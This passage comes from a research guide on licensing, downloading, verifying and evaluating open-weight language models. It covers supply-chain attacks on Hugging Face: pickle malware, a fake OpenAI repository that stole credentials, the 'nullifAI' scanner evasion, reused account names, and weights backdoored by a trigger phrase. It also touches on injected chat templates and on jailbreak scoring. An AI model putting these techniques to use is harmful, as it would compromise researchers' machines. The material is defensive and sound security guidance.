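People who build on a model often fail to pass on its terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) traced licences through 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on the Hub and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence. This is probably not the rate of licence violations, because a developer can put an application's own code under MIT even if the program downloads a model with stricter terms. But someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn about the model's restrictions.

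*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 6,664 models labelled with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text that should accompany copies. This is a small problem for most researchers, since the standard texts are easy to find. A permissive label on a model whose parent has stricter terms is harder to deal with.

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on text from R1. The Hub lists it under MIT, and its name does not begin with "Llama", although the model card says the original model came under the Llama 3.1 licence. DeepSeek could put its own contribution under MIT, but could not cancel Meta's conditions on the rest. An evaluator who wants to modify and republish this model should therefore follow Meta's terms as well. In general, it's worth tracing a derivative back through the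 model tree to its first parent and reading the licence at each step.

### The case for and against use restrictions

Supporters of use restrictions argue that developers who publish a powerful model should be able to object when someone abuses it. If a company builds a fraud service on Llama, for example, Meta can cite the acceptable use policy when it asks a hosting company to take the service down. A clear ban may also deter businesses that want to stay within the law. Developers may also be more willing to publish a model if they can forbid the worst uses.

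The main weakness of a licence is that it is hard to enforce. A developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, and someone already breaking the law has little reason to worry about a licence. Many countries have also not settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, a developer might have to rely on contract law, which is a problem when the user got the files from a third party and never agreed to any terms.

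Rules for hosting companies are easier to enforce because the companies advertise their models and have lawyers who read licences. This makes Z.ai's security review more sensible than a general ban on misuse, at least for abuse through a large cloud service. The review does nothing about abuse elsewhere, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a review. noze reports that the model more than tripled its predecessor's performance at exploiting software flaws. By 2 September 2026, about a week after the release date noze gives, other people had published compressed versions that need less hardware.

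Much of the burden of vague restrictions falls on careful researchers. A university's lawyers may spend weeks deciding what counts as circumventing a safety measure, while people who plan to misuse the model ignore the question. Brand and Lambert similarly argue that undefined terms in commercial clauses create uncertainty and discourage adoption when there are plenty of other models to choose from. A ban on removing safeguards seems particularly badly designed, because it is unlikely to stop an attacker but could discourage someone from measuring how well the safeguards work.

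Developers could fix much of this with an explicit exception for good-faith safety research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to commit to not taking legal action against researchers who follow responsible practices and not suspending their accounts. The commitment on accounts matters mostly for models behind an API. The legal commitment would help with Llama, because researchers have to guess what Meta would tolerate under its policy. MIT and Apache 2.0 need no such exception because they do not restrict testing.

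A licence cannot make illegal research legal. For example, many countries ban the possession of sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, so a researcher who tests whether an image model generates them could commit a crime. Permission to run a model also does not cover using it to attack someone else's computers, so tests of hacking ability need systems that the researcher owns or has approval to attack.

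### Example: releasing a Llama model and a Qwen model

Suppose a university team studying deception plans to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B to lie about certain topics. It also plans to publish both fine-tuned models so that other groups can test lie detectors on them.

The Qwen model is the easier of the two. The team checks that the repository belongs to Qwen, saves the LICENSE file and confirms that it is Apache 2.0. It can then fine-tune the model and publish the result under almost any name that doesn't suggest Alibaba endorses the project. The new repository needs a copy of the Apache licence, any notices from the original and a statement of which files the team changed. If the team had picked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it could still publish the result for free, but it would have to pass the Qwen Community License on to users, and a company that wanted to host the model commercially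 would need Alibaba's permission. The licence for Qwen2.5-3B would have limited everyone to non-commercial use.

For the Llama model, each person who will download the files requests access through Meta's gate. The model handles only text, so members in the EU may take part. They could not do the same with the 11-billion-parameter version, which also accepts images. The team must give its derivative a name that begins with "Llama", such as Llama-3.2-3B-Liar, and display "Built with Llama" on the model's page. It must also include Meta's licence and a short attribution notice. It cannot put the whole model under MIT or Apache 2.0, so the model card should contain these lines:

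```
license: llama3.2
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct
```

The team should read the acceptable use policy before it starts training. The policy forbids using Llama to deceive people, but training a model to lie only in controlled experiments probably doesn't break that rule, especially if the model card explains the model's purpose. The risk of a violation is higher if the fine-tuning also removes the model's refusals. In that case the team could ask Meta for written permission, or run that part of the study only on Qwen.

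The team also has to keep track of which model generated its training data. If it used the Llama model to write the lies and then trained the Qwen model on them, the naming rule would apply to both releases. The second model would need a name like Llama-Qwen3.8-27B-Liar, even though its original weights came from Alibaba. The team can avoid this by generating the lies with Qwen3.8-27B, whose licence places no conditions on outputs.

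## Downloading the right files and checking them

Once a team has access to a model, it needs to download the right version and avoid running any harmful code that came with it. Most of the download is weights, but the smaller files also affect the model's behavior. A model with missing weights usually fails to load, but one with the wrong tokenizer settings or chat format may run without any error and give worse answers.

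### The files in a repository

The file list in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from Qwen/Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507*, a record of a user copying one of Alibaba's small models, is typical. It has 13 files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00003.safetensors and two more like it | The weights, split into three parts called shards |
| model.safetensors.index.json | A list of which shard holds each block of weights |
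| config.json | The model's design, such as the number and size of its layers |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | The model's vocabulary of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them |
| tokenizer_config.json | Other tokenizer settings, including the chat template |
| generation_config.json | Default settings for choosing each token, such as how much randomness to allow |
| README.md | The model card |
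| LICENSE | The licence text |
| .gitattributes | A list of the file types that Git should treat as large files |

An instruction-tuned model's chat template uses special markers to show where each message in a conversation begins and ends. Some repositories keep it in a separate file. For example, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* lists a chat_template.jinja file as well as 15 weight shards. DeepSeek provides a folder of Python scripts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead of a Jinja template, to convert conversations into the model's input format.

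Users sometimes replace these small files. In a Hugging Face discussion about Qwen3.8-27B, one user shared a chat template modified to work with the coding tool Claude Code. Researchers should read a replacement template before using it, because whoever writes a template can add hidden instructions to every conversation. They should also report the replacement, since the template can affect a model's scores.

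### Why "main" can change during a study

The current version of a repository is on a branch called "main". Download tools fetch the latest commit on this branch by default, and the developer can add a new commit at any time.

Many of these changes are harmless. Qwen updated the model card for Qwen3-8B about a month after uploading the model, and added a LICENSE file about two months after that. But Qwen also edited generation_config.json in the Qwen3-4B-FP8 repository after the first upload. A research team that downloaded the model both before and after this edit, and relied on the default settings, might get two sets of results that are not comparable.

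DeepSeek appears to have replaced a file without changing its name. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro repository contains a 4.48 MB PDF, and DeepSeek's page shows that its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, begins 8a03dada. Hugging Face's *vector-V4-Pro / DeepSeek_V4.pdf* is a copy of the same document from a duplicate of the repository, but its checksum begins f4cbe4fc, so the files differ.

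A model's name can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek published a separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, in August 2026. The new model supersedes the earlier preview, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). A paper from that autumn that mentions only "DeepSeek V4 Pro" could mean either model.

### Pinning a version and checking the files

To avoid these problems, researchers can pin the model, which means requesting one exact commit by its hash. Git computes this hash from the contents of the files and the earlier history, so nobody can change a file and keep the same hash. The hash also covers the weights, although Git does not store them directly. For each large file, Git stores a three-line text file with the real file's size and its 64-character SHA256 checksum. If the developer uploads new weights, their checksum changes, and so does the commit hash.

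The owner of a repository can also give a commit a readable label called a tag, such as "v1.0". Tags are less reliable for research because the owner can delete one and create it again on a different commit. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a user can request a branch, a tag or a hash, and the software finds the exact commit it refers to, which the study should record.

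Hugging Face's `hf` command-line tool can download and check a pinned model:

1. Open the repository's "Files and versions" tab on the Hub and copy the full 40-character commit hash. The seven-character version on the page is too short, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*.
2. List the files and their sizes before downloading them: `hf download Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B --revision COMMIT --dry-run`, with the full hash in place of COMMIT.
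3. Run the same command without `--dry-run`. The last line of output shows where the files are, and the folder's name should match the hash.
4. Compare the files with the Hub's checksums: `hf cache verify Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B --revision COMMIT`. Without the hash, this command checks the files against "main".
5. In the folder from step 3, run `sha256sum` on all the files and save the output with the study's results.

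The verification command reports any file that doesn't match. By default, it only warns about missing or extra files, but Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes options that turn these warnings into errors. A successful check shows that the files are the same as those on the Hub, but not that they are safe or that the uploader is who they claim to be.

Researchers who load models in Python with Hugging Face's Transformers library can pass the same hash as the `revision` setting. They need to do this for both the model and the tokenizer, because the library loads them separately.

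### Downloads, the local cache and mirrors

Older repositories often contain the same weights in several formats. In Hugging Face's GPT-2 example, the full download is 5.6 gigabytes, but the safetensors file that most researchers need is only 548 megabytes. Researchers can skip the other formats with the `--exclude` option. This is safer than using `--include` to select only the weights, which could leave out the tokenizer and settings.

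The tool keeps downloads in a folder called the cache, which other programs on the computer can share. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes the cache's three main parts. "Blobs" holds the files themselves, "snapshots" has a folder of links to those files for each downloaded commit, and "refs" records which commit "main" pointed to at the last download. When "main" moves to a new commit, a script set to load the latest version will download the new files and use them. The old files stay on the disk, so a team can return to the earlier version if it knows its commit hash.

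Running `hf cache prune` can delete the pinned version used in a study, because the command frees up space by removing every commit that no branch or tag in the cache points to. Editing cached files can also corrupt the cache. For example, Qwen suggests changing config.json if Qwen3.8-27B needs to handle more than 262,144 tokens. Researchers can avoid editing the cached file by changing a separate copy, made with the `--local-dir` option, or by passing the change to the program that runs the model. Qwen warns that this setting can reduce performance on shorter texts, so it should stay off in experiments that don't need the longer limit.

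The Hub stores large files with a system called Xet, which divides each file into chunks and keeps only one copy of identical chunks. The download tool sends the file's SHA256 checksum to the Xet service, which returns a list of the chunks and where to find them. The tool then fetches only the chunks it lacks and reassembles the file, which saves time when two versions of a model share much of their data. The Hub also displays a Xet hash for each large file, but the SHA256 checksum is more useful in a paper because standard software can compute it without Xet.

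Downloading one model rarely exceeds the Hub's limits on file requests, but a computing cluster can exceed them. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* gave the limits as 3,000 file requests every five minutes for each internet address without an account and 5,000 for a free account. If 200 machines sharing an address each request 20 files at once without logging in, they make 4,000 requests, and the Hub may return error 429, "Too Many Requests". Logging in with an access token raises the limit, but a better solution is to download the model once and copy it to the other machines.

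Some researchers use a mirror instead, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, because the Hub is slow or unavailable where they work. A model's ModelScope page has its own commit history, so a commit hash from the Hub does not identify the copy there. The checksums should still match if the files are the same. To compare a ModelScope download with the Hub's copy, researchers can run `hf cache verify` with the `--local-dir` option. A third-party tool on GitHub, hubdl, downloads from either site and keeps a list of file sizes and checksums.

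### Why loading a model can run code

Many older models store their weights in pickle, Python's format for saving objects to a file. Pickle files often have names such as pytorch_model.bin, or end in .pt, .pth or .ckpt. They contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call any function available on the computer, so someone can create a file that starts another program when a researcher loads it.

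The safetensors format removes this risk from the weights file. A safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights. The loading software reads the weights into memory without following any instructions from the file.

PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to run models, has also made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, it has blocked most kinds of object in these files by default, but users can turn this protection off, and older versions don't turn it on by default. It's better to use a safetensors version when one exists. If there is only a pickle file, a researcher can load it in an isolated virtual machine that holds no passwords, then save the weights as safetensors.

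A repository with safetensors weights can still contain harmful code. Some models have a design that Transformers does not yet support, so the developer includes Python files that define it. Transformers runs these files only if the user agrees, usually by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code can then do anything the user's account can do, including reading private files. Before agreeing, a researcher should read the code and pin the commit. If config.json refers to code in a different repository, the researcher should pin that code separately with the `code_revision` setting.

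Safetensors also doesn't protect against weights that make the model behave badly. For example, someone could fine-tune a model to write insecure software when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The file would load normally and pass a malware scan.

### Malicious uploads and impersonation

In early 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models on the Hub that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. Hugging Face had not detected any of them, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by HITB (2024). Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog called 10 "truly malicious". *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of the flagged models could open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. It adds that 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow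 Keras, so pickle was not the only problem.

More recent cases were less likely to be demonstrations. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) analysed two pickle files from a repository called cgruzicka/test-lora-weights. When loaded, they searched for sensitive files, collected the computer's environment variables and connected to outside servers. Environment variables are settings that programs can read, and researchers often keep their Hugging Face token in one. If that token permits only downloads, a thief could not use it to change the team's own models.

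Other attackers imitate well-known developers. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. It added an instruction to run a file called start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on other systems. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes what happened next:

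1. loader.py displayed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model.
2. A function named as if it checked the files' checksums turned off a security check on internet connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site.
3. On Windows, the command downloaded more software in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message.
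4. The final program collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data, and sent them to the attacker.

This attack did not depend on the weights' format, so choosing safetensors would not have prevented it. The repository also looked popular, reaching first place on the Hub's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit two auto-generated patterns.

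HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious program in six repositories from another account, anthfu. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, like the real model, and two had names beginning with Qwen3.6. The real DeepSeek repository also includes Python scripts for users to run, so someone who found the fake might not have been suspicious. The best protection is to follow the link from the developer's own website and check the owner's name on the Hub. The Hub's "Base only" search filter, which Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in May, helps a little by hiding derivatives, but a fake that doesn't declare a parent model could probably still appear.

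### Abandoned account names

Downloading a model by its correct name can still fetch the wrong model, because Hugging Face lets people register the names of deleted accounts. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this.

Suppose a company called DentalAI deletes its account. Scripts that download its models stop working. If an attacker then registers the name and uploads a harmful model under the old address, the scripts will download that model.

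The second route is harder to notice. If DentalAI transfers its models to another company before deleting its account, the Hub redirects requests for the old addresses to the new owner. Users' scripts keep working, so they have no reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect ends and the same scripts fetch the harmful version.

Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services still offered models whose Hub accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, giving them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to model addresses an attacker could claim. Google now scans daily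 for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks users from deploying them, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the general risk remained.

Pinning a model to a commit hash is a strong defence against an attacker who recreates a repository under the same name. The attacker cannot put different files under the original hash, so a script that requests that hash would fail instead of loading the new model. A team that keeps its own verified copy does not have to download the model again.

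### The limits of Hugging Face's scanning

Hugging Face has used PickleScan since 2023 to look for dangerous instructions in uploaded pickle files, according to a post on DEV Community. It also works with the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, and encourages developers to use safetensors. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The Hub had fewer than three million public models at the time, so the four million probably includes several versions of the same model. The 352,000 issues include suspicious ones as well as unsafe ones, so the figure is not a count of malware.

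Attackers can get around the scanners. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a method the security company ReversingLabs named "nullifAI". The attackers compressed a PyTorch file with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, so PickleScan could not read it properly. They also put the harmful code at the start of the pickle data. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so this code could run even if the rest of the file failed to load.

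The Hub does not always block downloads of files it has marked as unsafe. When Ali reported cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, the Hub had already marked it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Malicious files can also stay on the Hub for days. An attacker uploaded malware disguised as a Qwen2 model on 27 March 2026, and it was still there when a researcher reported it three days later, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*.

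The Hub shows a "Safe" label beside some files, but this means only that the scanners found no problem. In the listing for deepresearch001, in *27*, the chat template has the label, while config.json and the first weight shard do not. A missing label is not evidence of malware, but it means researchers cannot assume that someone has checked every file.

### What to record in a paper

A paper should identify the model precisely enough for someone else to obtain the same files. For Qwen3.8-27B, the record could look like this:

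```
Repository:  Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B, Hugging Face Hub
Commit:      [full 40-character hash]
Downloaded:  1 December 2026
Checksums:   SHA256 for every file, in SHA256SUMS.txt
Licence:     Apache 2.0, text saved from the same commit
Changes:     none
```

If the files came from a mirror, the first line should name it. The last line should mention any replacement chat template, edited configuration or conversion from pickle to safetensors. If the chosen commit has no LICENSE file, as in the early versions of Qwen3-8B, the team should save the model card and any licence it links to.

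The checksums can go in an appendix or beside the study's code. If the developer deletes the repository, other researchers can still use them to check a copy from a mirror or a colleague.

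## Running the model and getting a reproducible score

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). A research team can estimate the memory required before downloading anything, and often uses that estimate to decide whether to run the model itself or pay someone else to run it.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, an 8-bit weight one byte and a 4-bit weight half a byte.

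| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 billion | 56 GB | 28 GB | 14 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |

Compressed models are usually a little larger than this because some weights stay at a higher precision. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the experts (blocks of weights that the model switches between) use 4 bits per weight and everything else uses 8, according to NVIDIA, so the total is somewhat above 800 GB. The model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

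The model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, in what is called the key-value (KV) cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. The design that Qwen published for Qwen3.8-27B is enough to work out the size. Only 16 of its 64 layers store results for every token. Each of these layers stores a key and a value for each of four "heads", and each key or value consists of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that gives:

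2 × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

A conversation at the model's full length of 262,144 tokens therefore needs about 17 GB on top of the weights, and one of 32,768 tokens needs about 2 GB. If all 64 layers worked this way, the figures would be four times as large.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, just enough for the 16-bit Qwen model and either one full-length conversation or eight of 32,768 tokens each. The eight shorter conversations are usually more useful for an evaluation, because the team can run eight test questions at once. A 4-bit copy would fit on a 24 GB gaming card with some room for the cache.

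DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a whole server. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which is too little even for the 4-bit weights. Eight of the newer H200s have about 1,130 GB and eight B200s about 1,440 GB, so either server has enough memory. The 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 would nearly fill the B200 server, so in practice that model needs more than one server.

### Where to run it

Buying a GPU makes sense for a group that tests small models every week. For larger models, most groups rent a machine by the hour, which gives them the same control over the software. They should check which GPU they get each time, since a cloud company may offer several types under similar names.

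Academic groups can also apply for time on shared machines, such as the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers or Isambard-AI in the UK. Access can be free, but the group has to write a proposal and wait in a queue. Some of these machines have no internet connection while a job is running, so the group has to copy the model over beforehand.

The last option, an inference provider, is quick to set up and often very cheap. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent 36,918 requests with one-word answers to hosted open models for $7.20. By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company's full test suite for checking a Kimi installation took 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

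A team that runs the model itself needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. vLLM and SGLang are popular on servers, and llama.cpp and Ollama on personal computers. Hugging Face's Transformers is slower but often serves as the reference. With vLLM, this command starts a pinned version of Qwen3.8-27B:

```
vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B --revision COMMIT \
  --tokenizer-revision COMMIT --max-model-len 65536
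```

The last setting limits the length of a conversation and therefore its memory use. The command creates an API on the team's machine, so the team can develop a test cheaply with a provider and then run the final version locally with few changes.

### Do providers serve the model they advertise?

Providers compete on price, and a compressed model is cheaper to run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists other changes a provider may make under the same model name, such as fine-tuning the model, watermarking its text, rewriting prompts or altering the default settings. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored seven providers on what they disclose and found that the main gaps in disclosure concerned quantization and changes to the underlying model.

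Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with the weights Meta had published. They gave each provider 25 prompts, all asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. (For the two smaller models, they also ran separate tests of coding and general requests, with 20 prompts each.) They also collected answers from their own copy of the model and calculated a distance between the two sets:

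distance = S(own, own) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(own, host)

Here S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions have the same character. If the provider runs the same model, its answers resemble the researchers' answers as much as the researchers' answers resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero.

Eleven of the 31 failed the test. Perplexity's versions failed every time, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every time. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were also less varied than they should have been, so a sampling setting, rather than different weights, could have caused the gap.

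In November 2025, Moonshot AI tested providers of its own models by sending each one 4,000 requests that might require a tool call, a structured request to run another program such as a search engine. For Kimi K2 0905, every tool call from Moonshot's API was correctly formatted, but at several providers only about 72% were, according to Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

The same table shows the official weights scoring only 76% on plain vLLM and 73% on plain SGLang, so a low score does not by itself show that a provider altered the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains most of the gap. Moonshot's API has an extra component, the "Enforcer", which prevents the model from calling a tool that the user has not offered. The providers at 72% may well have been running the right weights without it. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in the result. Still, its test has helped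 find real faults, and the evaluation tool EvalScope now includes it.

Parikh's October 2026 study is the broadest recent check of whether hosted models are what they are supposed to be. Parikh gave 96 hosted versions of 13 open models prompts such as "Name a smell" and "Name a villain", and compared their answers with those of 94 known models. Each model's answers to such prompts are surprisingly consistent. Of the 96 hosted versions, 92 most resembled the model they were supposed to be.

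One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies named the model as Gemma 4, and the provider billed for exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would have used. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts, and the listing had disappeared by 20 October. On the day of the test, OpenRouter had sent four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick to this provider. A team that let OpenRouter choose the provider could therefore have published Llama results that came partly from Gemma.

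These numbers don't show that providers have improved since 2024. Parikh's main test only identifies which of 94 models the answers most resemble, so a compressed copy would probably pass. When Parikh compared each version with the same model at other providers, 22 of the 96 differed. Some of these differences came from reasoning settings. Of the 15 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had it reason before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. One-word answers also can't reveal problems that build up over a long output. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested long sequences on seven routes to hosted models and found that some strayed further from the reference than others.

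Researchers who use a router such as OpenRouter should name one provider in each request and turn off automatic switching. They can also check for hidden text at almost no cost by applying the official chat template on their own computer and comparing the token count with the one the provider reports, as *AgentProv* (2026) did. According to Parikh, the counts did not match for 44% of the 75 hosted models in that study. A mismatch can mean an added prompt, a different template or another model, so the next step is to find out which. For an important result, it's worth renting a machine for a few hours to repeat part of the test on downloaded weights.

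### How a harness turns answers into a score

Most researchers use an evaluation harness to run a benchmark. The harness turns each question into a prompt, sends it to the engine or provider, finds the answer in the response and scores it. Common ones include EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

Before running a new test, a team should try to reproduce a score that the developer has published. Qwen reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8-27B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. A team that gets 70% has probably set something up wrong. The team should first read the developer's notes, because the published scores for a benchmark may not all come from the same test. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and retested most of the models, but it copied Claude Opus 4.6's score from Anthropic.

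The engine alone can make a large difference to a model's score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on Transformers and five other engines, using the same weights, prompts and GPU. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on Transformers and 61.9% on Ollama. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, varied by 8.9 points between engines. In a safety evaluation, a difference of that size could determine whether a model appears to improve on its predecessor.

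Most of the largest gaps came from two of Ollama's defaults. One added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points. The other discouraged the model from repeating tokens, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points, probably because a maths answer has to repeat the same numbers from one line to the next. Pape and colleagues measured these effects separately, so the two gains do not simply add up.

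### Chat templates

Even a small mistake in a chat template, or in how the engine applies it, can make a model perform very badly. vLLM's article gives a detailed example. On Moonshot's tool-calling test, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's API, but only 218 when the article's author ran the official weights on vLLM. There were three problems:

1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the user's message instead of answering.
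2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's code in the middle of the prompt.
3. Some older messages labelled tool calls in a format that Kimi does not use. The model copied the format, and vLLM then failed to read its answer.

Moonshot changed the template and tokenizer settings to fix the first two problems, which also made the third less common. Valid tool calls rose to 1,007 with no change to the weights.

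A team that had pinned Kimi K2 to a revision from before the template fix would have got the same bad result every time. Teams can reduce this risk by reading the repository's later commits before the main experiment and moving to a newer one if it repairs the template.

The best check is to read the final prompt for two or three questions, after the harness and engine have processed it. Each marker should appear once, there should be no unexpected system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), and the text should end where the model's answer begins. A base model usually needs no chat template.

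The worked examples in a prompt can affect a model's score as much as the prompt's format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples before each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions and changed only their order. Across five orders, the score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This test of one model is too small to show how common such variation is, but it is a good reason to keep the order fixed.

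### The 2023 dispute over LLaMA's score

In 2023, Hugging Face's leaderboard gave Meta's largest LLaMA model (65 billion parameters) about 49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta had reported about 63%. The disagreement affected which open model people thought was best, because the leaderboard ranked LLaMA below Falcon-40B, a new model from Abu Dhabi. Many people asked whether Meta had exaggerated or the leaderboard was wrong.

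Hugging Face found that three widely used programs scored MMLU in different ways. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's HELM counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the most likely of all possible next tokens. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly.

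LLaMA scored about 64% with the first two programs and 49% with the third. Falcon scored between 53% and 57% on all three, so it beat LLaMA only on the leaderboard's version. Meta and Hugging Face had both reported real results, but from different tests with the same name. EleutherAI later changed its harness to match the original code.

The same kind of mistake is still easy to make. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave an accuracy between 75% and 77%, and the fourth gave 21%, slightly worse than guessing. The fourth used a chat template but still read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the response, where the model was not necessarily about to write a letter. The equivalent gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so a method that works for one model may fail for another.

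### Finding the answer in the text

When a model writes out its reasoning, the harness has to find the final answer. Verma generated one set of GSM8K answers with Qwen3-8B and marked it with three different rules:

- Taking the last number in the response gave 90.4%.
- Taking the number after a special answer marker gave 87.9%.
- Looking for phrases such as "the answer is", or an equals sign at the end, gave 54.6%.

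The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. None of the three rules is right for every model, so a team should check the marking of perhaps fifty responses by hand, including some that the harness marked incorrect.

Safety tests are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether a response is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tried eight attacks on three models and scored the responses in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the scoring method. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless you know what counted as a success.

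### Sampling settings

The sampling settings determine how the engine chooses each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, and higher temperatures increase the chance of choosing less likely ones. The top-p and top-k settings exclude the least likely tokens.

Some reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves at temperature 0, which many researchers choose because it seems more reproducible. That setting may also differ from how people use the model. For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the strange Kimi scores that users reported, and its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when reasoning is on.

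Temperature 0 can also hide rare behavior. Suppose a model gives in to a certain harmful request once in 50 tries at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it would probably refuse every time. A single try at the normal temperature would catch the problem 2% of the time, and 50 tries would catch it at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). It is usually better to use the developer's recommended settings, ask each question several times and report the average. For safety tests, researchers should also report how often the worst response appeared.

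### Reasoning budget

Engines and harnesses limit how many tokens a model can write, and a low limit can make a good model look useless. Verma changed only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with reasoning turned off:

| Limit in tokens | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

With reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Setting the limit well above what the model needs adds little computation, because the model usually stops when it has finished. In a separate run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average length by only three tokens. Harder tasks need much higher limits. For long tasks with tools, the Qwen team suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which would take up 17 GB of cache for a single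 answer.

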